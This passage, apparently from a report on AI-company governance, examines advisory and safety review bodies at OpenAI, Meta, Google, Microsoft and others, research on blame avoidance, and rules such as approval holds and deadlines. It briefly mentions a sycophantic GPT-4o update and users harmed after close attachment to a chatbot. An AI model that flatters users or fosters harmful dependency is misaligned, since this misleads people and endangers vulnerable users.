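In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 names. Officers did not receive live alerts. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the old ethics board, objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny.

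Axon had ruled out facial recognition only for the time being, so the trial did not break a permanent promise. The technology may also have improved a great deal in six years. But the board that had specified the improvement it wanted was no longer there to judge whether Axon had achieved it. A company that accepts conditional advice could prevent this by naming someone to check the conditions before it changes its policy.

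### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers and clinicians who study how technology affects people's emotions and mental health. OpenAI asked them to give advice, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but stated that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

The experts had some influence. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted individual members about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first, how to notify parents if a teenager seemed to be in distress, and what tone those messages should take. OpenAI had already decided to offer the controls, so this advice helped it carry out its own plan.

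OpenAI was less receptive to the council's views on ChatGPT's planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic conversations. Altman announced the idea on X in October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, he had not warned his employees.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member cited users who had killed themselves after becoming closely attached to the chatbot, and said the company might be building a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had told the council that the plan would proceed anyway.

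It is unclear whether the members formally voted. The Decoder describes a vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says only that they were unanimous in their warnings. Both articles rely on the Journal, so they do not confirm each other. Engadget counts eight members, while OpenAI's page listed six by June 2026. Two members may have left, but no evidence connects any departure to adult mode.

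The worry about minors was well founded, because OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users would have gained access. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

OpenAI's public statements answer some of the council's objections. Altman had said that the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults", which is a reason to let people take some risks with their own emotional lives. That reason does not apply to children whom the system mistakes for adults. The comparison with industry standards does little to address this problem either, because an error rate that is acceptable for advertising may be too high for sexual content. It is not known whether OpenAI gave the council a fuller reply.

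OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. It delayed the launch several times, and in early March postponed it indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget. The Decoder reports that internal concerns and technical problems also played a part. OpenAI's staff had warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users neglecting their real relationships.

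OpenAI postponed adult mode before the Journal described the council's opposition, so embarrassment over that report cannot explain the delay. The members may have influenced the decision privately, or the age-detection problem may have been enough to cause it. OpenAI said in March that adult mode was still coming, so it had neither accepted the council's advice nor acted against it.

If OpenAI had launched on schedule, it would have overridden the council, since it had heard the objections and told the council it would proceed. The indefinite delay leaves the matter less settled. OpenAI could fix its age detection and release the feature without returning to the question of emotional dependency. The council could raise that question again only if it learned of the new launch date in time.

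### Meta's duty to reply

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts and can also recommend changes to the company's policies. Meta may reject these recommendations, but it has to respond publicly within 60 days.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between a binding decision and a recommendation. In June 2023 the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had to remove the video. The board also recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months, but Meta declined in August, saying a suspension would not be consistent with its policies. People could disagree with that reason, but they knew what Meta had decided.

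Meta adopts a good deal of the board's advice. By spring 2023 the board had made 191 recommendations. Meta had fully or partly implemented about two thirds of them, or had reported progress. The board's review of cross-check, a programme that gave extra review to posts by celebrities, politicians and other important users, produced 32 recommendations. Meta responded as follows:

| Meta's response | Recommendations |
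|---|---|
| Implement in full | 11 |
| Implement in part | 15 |
| Assess whether it is feasible | 1 |
| Take no further action | 5 |

Meta therefore accepted 26 of the 32 recommendations, or 81%, at least in part, which is evidence against the idea that companies ignore advisers. But it committed to doing everything the board had asked in only 34% of cases, and a partial change may leave out the most important part. A count also gives a small change to an explanatory page the same weight as a change to how Meta treats heads of state.

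These figures probably overstate how often an AI company would follow similar advice about its models. Many of the board's recommendations ask Meta to explain a rule or publish data, which costs far less than delaying a major product. The board can also choose recommendations that it expects Meta to accept. The more useful result for other companies is that Meta gave a definite answer to 31 of the 32 recommendations in the cross-check review, including the five it turned down, and deferred the other one.

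### When an override is a decision

If a chief executive publishes an expert group's objection and explains why the company will release the model anyway, that counts as a decision, because someone with authority has ruled on the question and given reasons. Even if the explanation is poor and the model is dangerous, the directors know whom to question, and the experts can show where the reasoning went wrong.

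A private override can also be a decision. If the chief executive addresses the Safety Advisory Group's objection in a written reply, the company has made a ruling, even though outsiders cannot see it. Where management has no duty to reply, publicity may still prompt it to answer, as happened at Axon. The risk of a non-decision is greatest when the advice is secret and management does not have to answer it.

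| | Management must answer | Management need not answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is public** | A rejection is an open decision, as with Meta's response on Hun Sen | Outside pressure may force an answer, as with Axon's drones |
| **Advice is secret** | A rejection is a decision that insiders can check | An objection can disappear when management approves the whole plan |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closest to the bottom right of the table, but its position is somewhat better because employees can request summaries of its recommendations and the company has to document why it accepts a model's risks. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's leadership has ever rejected the group's advice. The two may always have agreed, the group may recommend only what leadership will accept, or leadership may have overridden the group without announcing it.

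Publishing every recommendation would reveal some ways to misuse a model, and members might write more cautiously if they expected journalists to read their words. Leadership could avoid most of these problems by instead replying to each objection it rejects and sending the reply to the group and the directors before release. OpenAI already records the group's reasoning and its own justification for accepting the risk, so it would only need to add a few paragraphs explaining why the two differ.

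## Blame avoidance: why a body that does not decide can be useful

A written reply to an objection takes little time, but it records who made the decision. If the model later causes harm, anyone who reads the reply will know who dismissed the warning. A chief executive might therefore prefer to consult a committee without answering its objections.

Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for arranging decisions, duties or appearances to reduce the blame one will bear if things go wrong. It could explain why a company would pay for a review body that decides very little. But the accusation is easy to make, because almost any committee protects someone from blame.

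### Why officials fear blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

Suppose a policy would help 100 voters and hurt 60 others by the same amount each. The community would gain overall. But if people weigh a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain when they vote, the politician gets 120 units of blame and only 100 of credit. The politician does better by leaving the policy alone or getting someone else to adopt it.

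Weaver's strategies for avoiding blame include keeping a matter off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and joining the popular side once it is clear which side that is. Politicians may even give up discretion they could have used to earn credit. In an AI company, a rule that automatically blocked a release at a fixed test score would spare the chief executive an unpopular choice. It would also produce a clear decision, so blame avoidance does not always lead to a non-decision.

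Executives do not face voters, and those who own shares can gain a great deal from a successful launch. Weaver's argument probably fits a company's lawyers and safety managers better, because few people praise them when a release goes well but many would question them after a disaster.

### Three strategies

Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game*, groups the ways of avoiding blame into three strategies, and each has a likely example among AI companies.

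| Strategy | What officials do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Influence how people see the event, for instance with excuses or by keeping a low profile | Meta called the passages about children in its chatbot guidelines erroneous, although several departments had approved them |
| Agency | Give formal responsibility to someone else | Meta lets its Oversight Board make the final ruling on disputed posts |
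| Policy | Choose rules and procedures that leave less to be blamed for | OpenAI made the narrower of its two frameworks its official one under California law |

All three examples also have innocent explanations. The passages may have been a mistake, independent judges may handle disputes over speech better than a company, and a legal document may reasonably stick to what the law requires. Hood's strategies describe how an action can benefit the person who takes it, but that benefit is not always the reason they took it.

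Hood also argues that blame can be useful because it helps establish who is responsible. Executives who feared no blame would have less reason to pay for a careful review.

### Does passing on a decision pass on the blame?

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich, who were put in groups of four with 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could choose a split or hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it.

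One of the two remaining players, picked at random, could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher treated these deductions as a measure of blame. They also ran versions in which the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die, or could not choose the unfair split directly.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
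|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated and second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player left it to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| First player could only be fair or delegate, and second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating cut the first player's punishment by about 70%. The die gave less protection, perhaps because there was nobody else to punish.

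The first players seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when someone could. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and punishers did not become harsher toward those who delegated. In the main version with punishment, delegating also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

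Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring a player's responsibility by how much the player's move raised the chance of the unfair result. The chance was about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, the share of second players who chose the unfair result when given the choice, and the second player's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. On this measure, a first player who delegates bears about 2% of the responsibility.

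If 95% of second players had chosen unfairly, the chance of an unfair outcome would have been about 69% at the start and 95% after delegation. The first player's share of the responsibility would then be about 84%. By the same reasoning, a committee that approves everything should protect a chief executive from very little blame, as long as outsiders know its record.

People may not reason so carefully. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a related experiment by the economist Lucas Coffman, in which a player could take money from an intermediary, leaving the intermediary nothing to share with a third person. Observers punished this player less than one who kept the money from the third person directly, even though the intermediary had no real choice. A committee with no power might therefore still absorb some blame.

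Someone who delegates a decision may also feel less responsible for it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. An executive who appoints a committee could get a similar result by choosing lenient reviewers, without asking them to be lenient.

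These experiments are better evidence about bodies that make binding decisions than about advisers, because the second player in Zurich made the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not make the final decision on releases. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that companies may hire consultants partly to shift blame for unpopular decisions, but they did not test whether taking advice shifts blame.

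The effect was also much smaller when researchers asked ordinary citizens about a public service. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), James, Jilke and colleagues showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly maintained streets in an imaginary town. They told one group that politicians managed the repairs, another that a unit within the local government did, and a third that a private company did. They told a fourth group nothing about who managed the repairs. Everyone then rated the politicians' blame from 0 to 100.

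| Who managed the repairs | Average blame for politicians |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| Politicians | 80.6 |
| Unit within the local government | 76.4 |
| Private company | 77.9 |

The internal unit reduced blame by about 4 points compared with direct management by politicians. The smaller reduction for the private company was not statistically significant, and neither arrangement led to less blame than telling people nothing. James and colleagues suggest that people blamed the politicians for choosing a private company. A technology company might likewise be blamed for its choice of advisers.

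*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and found that contracting out did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the West. Delegation therefore seems to shift some blame, but the amount depends on the audience and on who receives the task. Critics of an AI company are probably more like the citizens than the students, since they seldom know exactly who made which choice.

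### When governments appoint inquiries

After a disaster, a government can appoint an inquiry, which gives ministers a reason to postpone their answers. An inquiry can also take an issue away from other investigators, such as parliamentary committees. But an independent inquiry may blame the ministers who appointed it.

In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) studied when British governments took this risk. Using newspaper coverage from 1984 to 2003, he identified 620 issues that did not lead to an inquiry. He compared a random sample of these with issues that did, to see whether the latter had anything unusual in common. Coders judged how close the blame lay to the government, and counted it as remote if it fell on private individuals, companies or local authorities.

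He found that short-term blame avoidance, the amount of media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry. This is better evidence than a single suspicious case because it covers two decades and includes cases where ministers appointed no inquiry. But he still inferred ministers' motives from a pattern in their choices.

Ministers can also limit the risk after they appoint an inquiry. Flinders (2024), in *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*, describes a long-standing complaint that ministers choose the chair, set the terms of reference, control the resources and can ignore the recommendations. Companies have similar powers over the investigations they commission. After the failed attempt to remove Altman, for example, OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate and then announced the results itself.

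### What management and members stand to gain

A chief executive who has consulted a committee can later say that experts reviewed the model. This is true even if the experts objected, and if their advice is secret, outsiders will not know that they did. But a published objection makes the executive look reckless if something goes wrong. Management is therefore safest from blame with a respected committee that never takes a position.

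Passing on blame may be a mistake, however. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, by Miller and Reeves, reports experiments in which people thought more highly of political executives who accepted responsibility in a crisis than of those who deflected it. OpenAI accepted responsibility in a similar way when it admitted its mistake over the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If Miller and Reeves' result also holds for companies, a chief executive has less to gain from a vague committee than the theory suggests.

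Committee members have their own reason to request more study instead of making a ruling, because a request exposes them to less blame. If they approve a model that causes serious harm, people will ask why they missed the danger, and if they block a model that was safe, colleagues will blame them for lost revenue and wasted work.

Suppose that members expect the following amounts of blame, and that the company may release the model while the study is still running:

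| Vote | Blame if the model is harmful | Blame if it is safe | Expected blame at a 5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ask for more study | 20 | 1 | 1.95 |

If *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, asking for more study has an expected blame of 20*p* + (1 − *p*). This is less than the 100*p* for approval whenever *p* is above about 1.2%, and less than the 10(1 − *p*) for refusal whenever *p* is below about 31%. A member who cared only about avoiding blame would ask for more study anywhere between those two values, whether or not they could learn anything from it.

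Making members answer for such requests would not necessarily make them more cautious. If the blame for a harmful model released during a study rose from 20 to 90, the expected blame for asking at a 5% risk would be 5.45, and the member would approve the model instead.

The figures also depend on who knows how each member voted. Few people outside OpenAI know who sits on its Safety Advisory Group, so the public may never blame a member for a bad approval. But managers will know who opposed a launch, and leadership controls reappointments, so approval could be the safest vote for a member.

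Some members do take a position. Axon's ethics board opposed the Taser drone pilot, and OpenAI's well-being council opposed adult mode. Neither body could stop the company, so its members had little reason to fear blame for a lost product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and has mostly done so by asking for information. These cases fit the idea that members with power are more careful about taking a position, but three bodies are too few to establish it, and the committee may have needed the information.

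### Google's external council

Google's experience in 2019 shows that a review body can attract blame instead of absorbing it. The company had adopted a set of AI principles the year before, after a staff revolt forced it to retreat from a military contract, according to *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019).

On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council had eight members, including a philosopher, a mathematician and a former diplomat, and was to meet four times that year. It would consider difficult cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

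Two appointments caused trouble immediately. MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* reported that Google had appointed Dyan Gibbens, whose company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, although thousands of Google employees had protested against Google's work on drone imaging. The appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, caused more anger. Employees objected to her comments about transgender people and immigration.

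Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council on 30 March. Two days later, employees circulated a petition for James's removal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. ABC7 News' *Google dissolves artificial intelligence ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that more than 2,000 employees eventually demanded the removal. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google added a note to its original post saying that the council could not "function as we wanted" and that the company was ending it.

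ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* described the council as an attempt to avoid another backlash like the one over Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-imaging programme. Walker instead said its purpose was to bring diverse perspectives to Google's work. Both could be true, since a company that has just been through a revolt has good reason to want advice as well as protection.

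If Google did want protection, it needed members its critics would accept. It chose people with very different politics, possibly to look balanced, and many employees took one of the appointments as an insult. Google alone had chosen the members, so it took all the blame. The politicians in the street-repair experiment had a similar problem when they handed the work to a private company.

Joining the council was risky for its members too. Acquisti had to explain his resignation publicly before the council had even met, and those who stayed faced questions about serving with James. Other experts may have considered this when a technology company next asked them to serve.

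Nobody had yet put a case to the council, so the episode was not a non-decision about any Google product. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* reported that the council's subjects would have included the use of AI by authoritarian states and algorithms that treat groups unequally. Google's staff and executives already had authority over these questions and kept it. Google openly decided to close the council, although it gave only a vague reason and promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

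### Testing for motive

Very few executives would write down that they set up a committee to avoid blame, so an investigator usually has to infer the motive from what the committee and the company did. The same conduct can have at least three other causes.

A committee's records may be vague because it has too much work, in which case they will be short and vague on everything, including models that nobody disputes. If members are avoiding blame, their records should be clear on easy cases and vague where an accident would be embarrassing. Extra staff should help an overloaded committee, but would not make members who fear blame more willing to rule.

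Members may also delay because they are uncertain. If so, they should be able to say what result would change their minds, and they should rule when they get it. Uncertainty is less likely to explain the delay if a member keeps finding new reasons to wait, although new results can raise new doubts.

A body may also not decide because everyone on it believes in the product, but members who think a model is safe should not mind signing an approval with reasons. If they support the release in conversation but will not sign, they are probably worried about how the approval would look later.

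Creating a safety body soon after a scandal is weaker evidence of blame avoidance than it seems, because companies often improve their procedures once a scandal has shown them what was wrong. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Jan Leike, a departing head of safety research, publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. The committee looks like a response to that criticism, but it went on to delay models, so it was more than a display. A new body is more suspicious if it has no power over whatever caused the scandal.

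Direct evidence would be much stronger. An investigator might find a message asking a reviewer to remove the word "unsafe" from a report, or two drafts of the minutes, only one of which named the person who accepted a risk. Former staff might testify that managers told them to discuss a problem only by telephone. Even this evidence would need careful interpretation, because a company can have security reasons for keeping the details of a dangerous model out of ordinary documents.

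Researchers have found it hard to confirm the theory in detail even when officials respond in public. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues examined failures in school-leaving exams in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. They expected officials to move in stages from denying the problem to accepting responsibility for it, and estimated how each response affected blame the next day. The results were consistent with the general idea of blame avoidance but did not precisely match the predicted stages. Outsiders can measure far less when an AI company conducts its reviews internally.

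Blame avoidance is therefore a plausible account of why a company might set up a review body or keep it weak, but no documents establish this motive in any case at an AI company. The experiments show that people respond to the chance of shifting blame, and the British inquiries suggest that politicians do so when the stakes are high. This evidence does not establish why a particular committee asked for another month of tests.

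### How liability changes the incentives

American company law gives directors a reason to keep better records. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and that its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have an interest in being able to show that they monitored the safety of their models.

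The duty in that case is to make a good-faith effort to set up an oversight system and pay attention to it. Directors do not have to reach the right answer or rule on every objection. A board could therefore protect itself fairly well with a safety committee, regular briefings and full minutes, even if it left a particular dispute unsettled.

Liability can also make people write less. Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors became evidence in a lawsuit less than three years later, and other executives may now be less willing to put such concerns in writing. Public promises carry a similar risk under SB 53. A company can reduce both risks by keeping full minutes that outsiders never see and publishing a short framework that is hard to break.

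## When review bodies do decide, and which rules make them

Some committees at technology companies have turned down business that their colleagues wanted, and the safety committee of OpenAI's board has held back models. In most of these cases, the project could not go ahead until the committee had decided.

### Refusals at Google, Microsoft and IBM

The fullest public record of refusals is Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), in which the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM described several decisions that had not been public before.

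In September 2020 Google's cloud business considered helping a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. In October the committee that reviewed possible deals, made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against the project. Members concluded that the system would learn from past data and might repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. The committee also told the sales team that it would decline all deals about creditworthiness until research on bias had advanced enough.

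Google's company-wide panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers held back new services that read people's emotions, partly because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. But Google had offered a service since 2015 that sorted photographs of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Although the same concern applied to that service, another committee did not put it under review until 2021, and it apparently stayed available.

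At Microsoft, a panel spent more than two years debating software that could copy a voice from a short sample. The software could help people who had lost their speech but also produce political deepfakes. The panel approved a full release in February 2021, on condition that Microsoft verified the speaker's consent and that a specially trained team approved each purchase. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IBM's board of about 20 department leaders declined a client's request for facial recognition that would spot fevers and face coverings. It decided that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy.

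These were real decisions, made by insiders for stated reasons, which counts against the idea that only outsiders will refuse anything. But Google and IBM each turned away one client, which is much easier than holding back a flagship model. IBM also gave up its face-recognition service six months later. The accounts come from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had an incentive to pick cases that reflected well on their committees.

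### What a count of reviews leaves out

Microsoft still runs the programme that reviewed the voice software, now under the name Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies. It reviews cases where AI could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. In those twelve months, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

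In its account of these reviews, Microsoft does not say how many projects it refused, delayed or changed. The total it reports mainly measures incoming work, since a committee that approved all 450 cases as submitted would report the same total as one that refused 50 and changed 200.

A refusal rate would help but could also mislead, because teams that know a committee is strict will drop their worst ideas before submitting them. A very effective committee might therefore refuse almost nothing. Review can also improve a product without blocking it. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a tool that drafts summaries of radiologists' findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed in a patient's record until a radiologist had signed them off. For a voice feature in Copilot,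 the company's chatbot, the team blocked any output that strayed too far from the approved voices, so that the system could not mimic a real person.

These examples are good evidence that the reviews change some products, though Microsoft selected the examples. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that the company also claimed to have turned down some applications. A more useful annual table would divide the submissions into those approved unchanged, approved with changes, withdrawn, refused, and approved by management against the reviewers' advice. Microsoft could publish it without naming clients.

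Refusals are also hard to see from outside because a project that a committee stopped leaves little evidence beyond the minutes, whereas a harmful product leaves victims, lawsuits and angry former employees. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports a November 2025 interview with Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. The public learned of the two delays the committee had formally requested only because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit six months later.

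Outsiders can misjudge how often review bodies fail if they hear about a larger share of the failures than of the successes. Suppose review bodies settle 90 of 100 disputes properly and let 10 lapse. If outsiders hear about half of the failures but only one in 30 of the successes, they will know of five failures and three successes. They might conclude that the bodies usually fail, although the true failure rate is 10%. The real proportions are unknown, so we can learn from the documented failures at AI companies how a question gets lost, but not how often this happens.

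### Making the release wait

The most direct protection against a non-decision is a rule that nothing proceeds without the body's approval. An unanswered objection then delays the people who want to proceed, which gives them a reason to get it answered. The default when no decision is made also affects which safeguards a reviewer can obtain by bargaining, as in the earlier example.

China applies such a rule to a wide range of research. Its general measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require organisations working on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and someone from outside the organisation. It can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it, and work cannot start without its approval. For some projects,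 including certain algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that affect safety or health, a second group of experts must check the committee's conclusion.

In the United States, the strongest known arrangement came from OpenAI's restructuring. Based on a signed memorandum, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Under both sets of commitments, the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

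That last clause extends the authority of the board's committee beyond the categories in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's staff committee can decline to consider a danger, such as persuasion, because the framework does not list it, but the board's committee cannot decline for that reason. In the interview with O'Brien, Kolter included chatbots' effects on mental health among the subjects his committee should address.

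The California memorandum contains two committee powers that work differently when the committee stays silent. The committee's authority to halt a release has no effect unless the committee uses it. The committee also has a contractual right of approval over actions on safety and security, so if a release needs approval, the company cannot release the model until the committee approves it. Because the contract is private, outsiders cannot tell which power governs an ordinary release. Kolter's testimony that requests for data had delayed models suggests that releases wait in practice.

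Both Attorneys General also obtained a rule that, on safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. A director may no longer argue that a delay would cost too much money, but could still argue that it would let a less careful company take the lead or leave safety research short of funds, because both are claims about the mission. The rule therefore changes which arguments directors may use more than it changes the likely outcome, and nobody can check whether directors followed it unless they record their reasons.

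A rule that holds everything until approval delays useful products. It also fails if people can get round it, as Microsoft did with its GPT-4 test in India. The rule suits a small number of important releases better than thousands of minor changes.

### Deadlines

A deadline prevents a review body from putting off a question until it no longer matters. China's ethics committees normally have 30 days to rule after accepting an application. They can take longer in special cases, but must then set a new limit. Emergency reviews normally take no more than 72 hours. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

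Reviewers facing a deadline may rush. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its review deadlines were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. If the finding is right, reviewers under time pressure approved some drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer, and safety reviewers at an AI company would probably do the same in the last days before a launch.

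The effect of a deadline depends largely on what happens if it passes without a decision. If the model is released automatically, management can get its way by supplying evidence slowly. If the model is held back automatically, a reviewer can block it indefinitely without giving a reason, which is the "filibuster" that OpenAI wanted to prevent. The question can also go to a named person, such as the chief executive or the chair of the board, who must rule within a few days. This takes senior people some time, but it is the only one of the three options that ends with a ruling.

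### Written reasons and published overrides

When a company approves a whole release, a single objection can go unanswered. A duty to answer each serious objection in writing prevents this, but it has to cover approvals as well as refusals. China's measures require a committee to explain why it refused a project but not why it approved one, so a tired committee can save itself work by approving the project.

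The EU's code comes closer. A company that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, normally before release. The report must justify the claim that the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. A regulator who reads this can ask who made the judgment. But the code does not require a company to list its own staff's objections, so a well-written report could still omit one.

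Reasons take time to write and can end up in court, so lawyers may supply the same cautious paragraph for every case. A short reply to a specific objection is harder to turn into boilerplate, because the person who objected will notice if the reply doesn't address it.

A company can go further and publish its overrides, which makes it harder for management to disregard advice. But publication could reveal ways to misuse a model, and executives who want to avoid embarrassment may press reviewers to agree or choose more agreeable ones. A company could reduce these risks by publishing only a yearly count of the recommendations management rejected, with their broad subjects, and sending its directors the details of each rejection when it happens.

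### The power to open a case

A body that can start its own inquiry does not depend on frightened employees or on managers who control the agenda.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, set up a panel like this in 2016 for its health business, which was working with the Royal Free, a London hospital group, on an app that warned doctors about acute kidney injury. The hospitals had given DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, which had nine unpaid members. It could look into any part of the health business and had a budget to commission its own work, including a security audit and legal advice.

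The panel published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. It criticised the early handling of the data agreement and the lack of public engagement, and in its second report it pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Google. Management had little reason to raise these issues itself. But the panel could only publish its views and try to persuade the company. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled on the patient data, finding in July 2017 that the hospital group had broken the law.

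A review body's power to investigate is of little use if the company can abolish the body during an investigation. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health business, and the panel ended. Google said that a panel for a British unit would not suit a global one. That is plausible, but the panel had been asking about the unit's relationship with Google, and no body with the same freedom remained to examine the answer.

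The power has drawbacks even when it lasts. Members may choose cases because they are in the news, and staff have to stop their work to answer questions. A body with ten open cases may finish none of them. A limit on the number of open cases would force members to choose among them, as would a requirement to publish the body's findings on each case by a deadline.

### Staff and money

Part-time directors without their own staff may have to rely on managers to interpret the evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's committee, particularly if it could hire people.

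By September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that Calvin and others run through Encode and a legal advocacy group, had found no sign that OpenAI's nonprofit had hired anyone to oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money and run its operations, but it had no chief executive. The campaigners rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three of its 20 commitments, including the duty to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources. They found no outright breach of any commitment, and they acknowledged that much of the relevant information is private.

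Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's operating company and its nonprofit, testified in the Musk case that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since said that its safety committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. These positions are compatible if the company does the safety work and the committee checks it, but the committee would need people to do the checking.

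The California memorandum gives the nonprofit an unusually strong claim to staff and resources. The company must provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two cannot agree. A staff shortage would therefore be hard to blame on the company alone, because the nonprofit's directors could insist on more staff. The directors have not announced any such demand, so it is unclear whether they have made one privately and, if not, why.

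China's simpler measures require the organisation to give its committee staff, an office and money. In both systems the staff's careers would still depend on the organisation under review. Independent staff cost more and may repeat tests the company has already run. A dozen analysts would be a trivial expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on a training run. Hiring good ones might be harder, since they could earn far more by building models.

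### Who appoints the members

Members appointed by the chief executive have a reason to avoid rulings the chief executive would dislike. If someone else appoints them, they no longer have that reason, though the new appointer may have interests too.

At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board appoints the company's board, but in September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain objected that directors could hardly supervise themselves. It also noted that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

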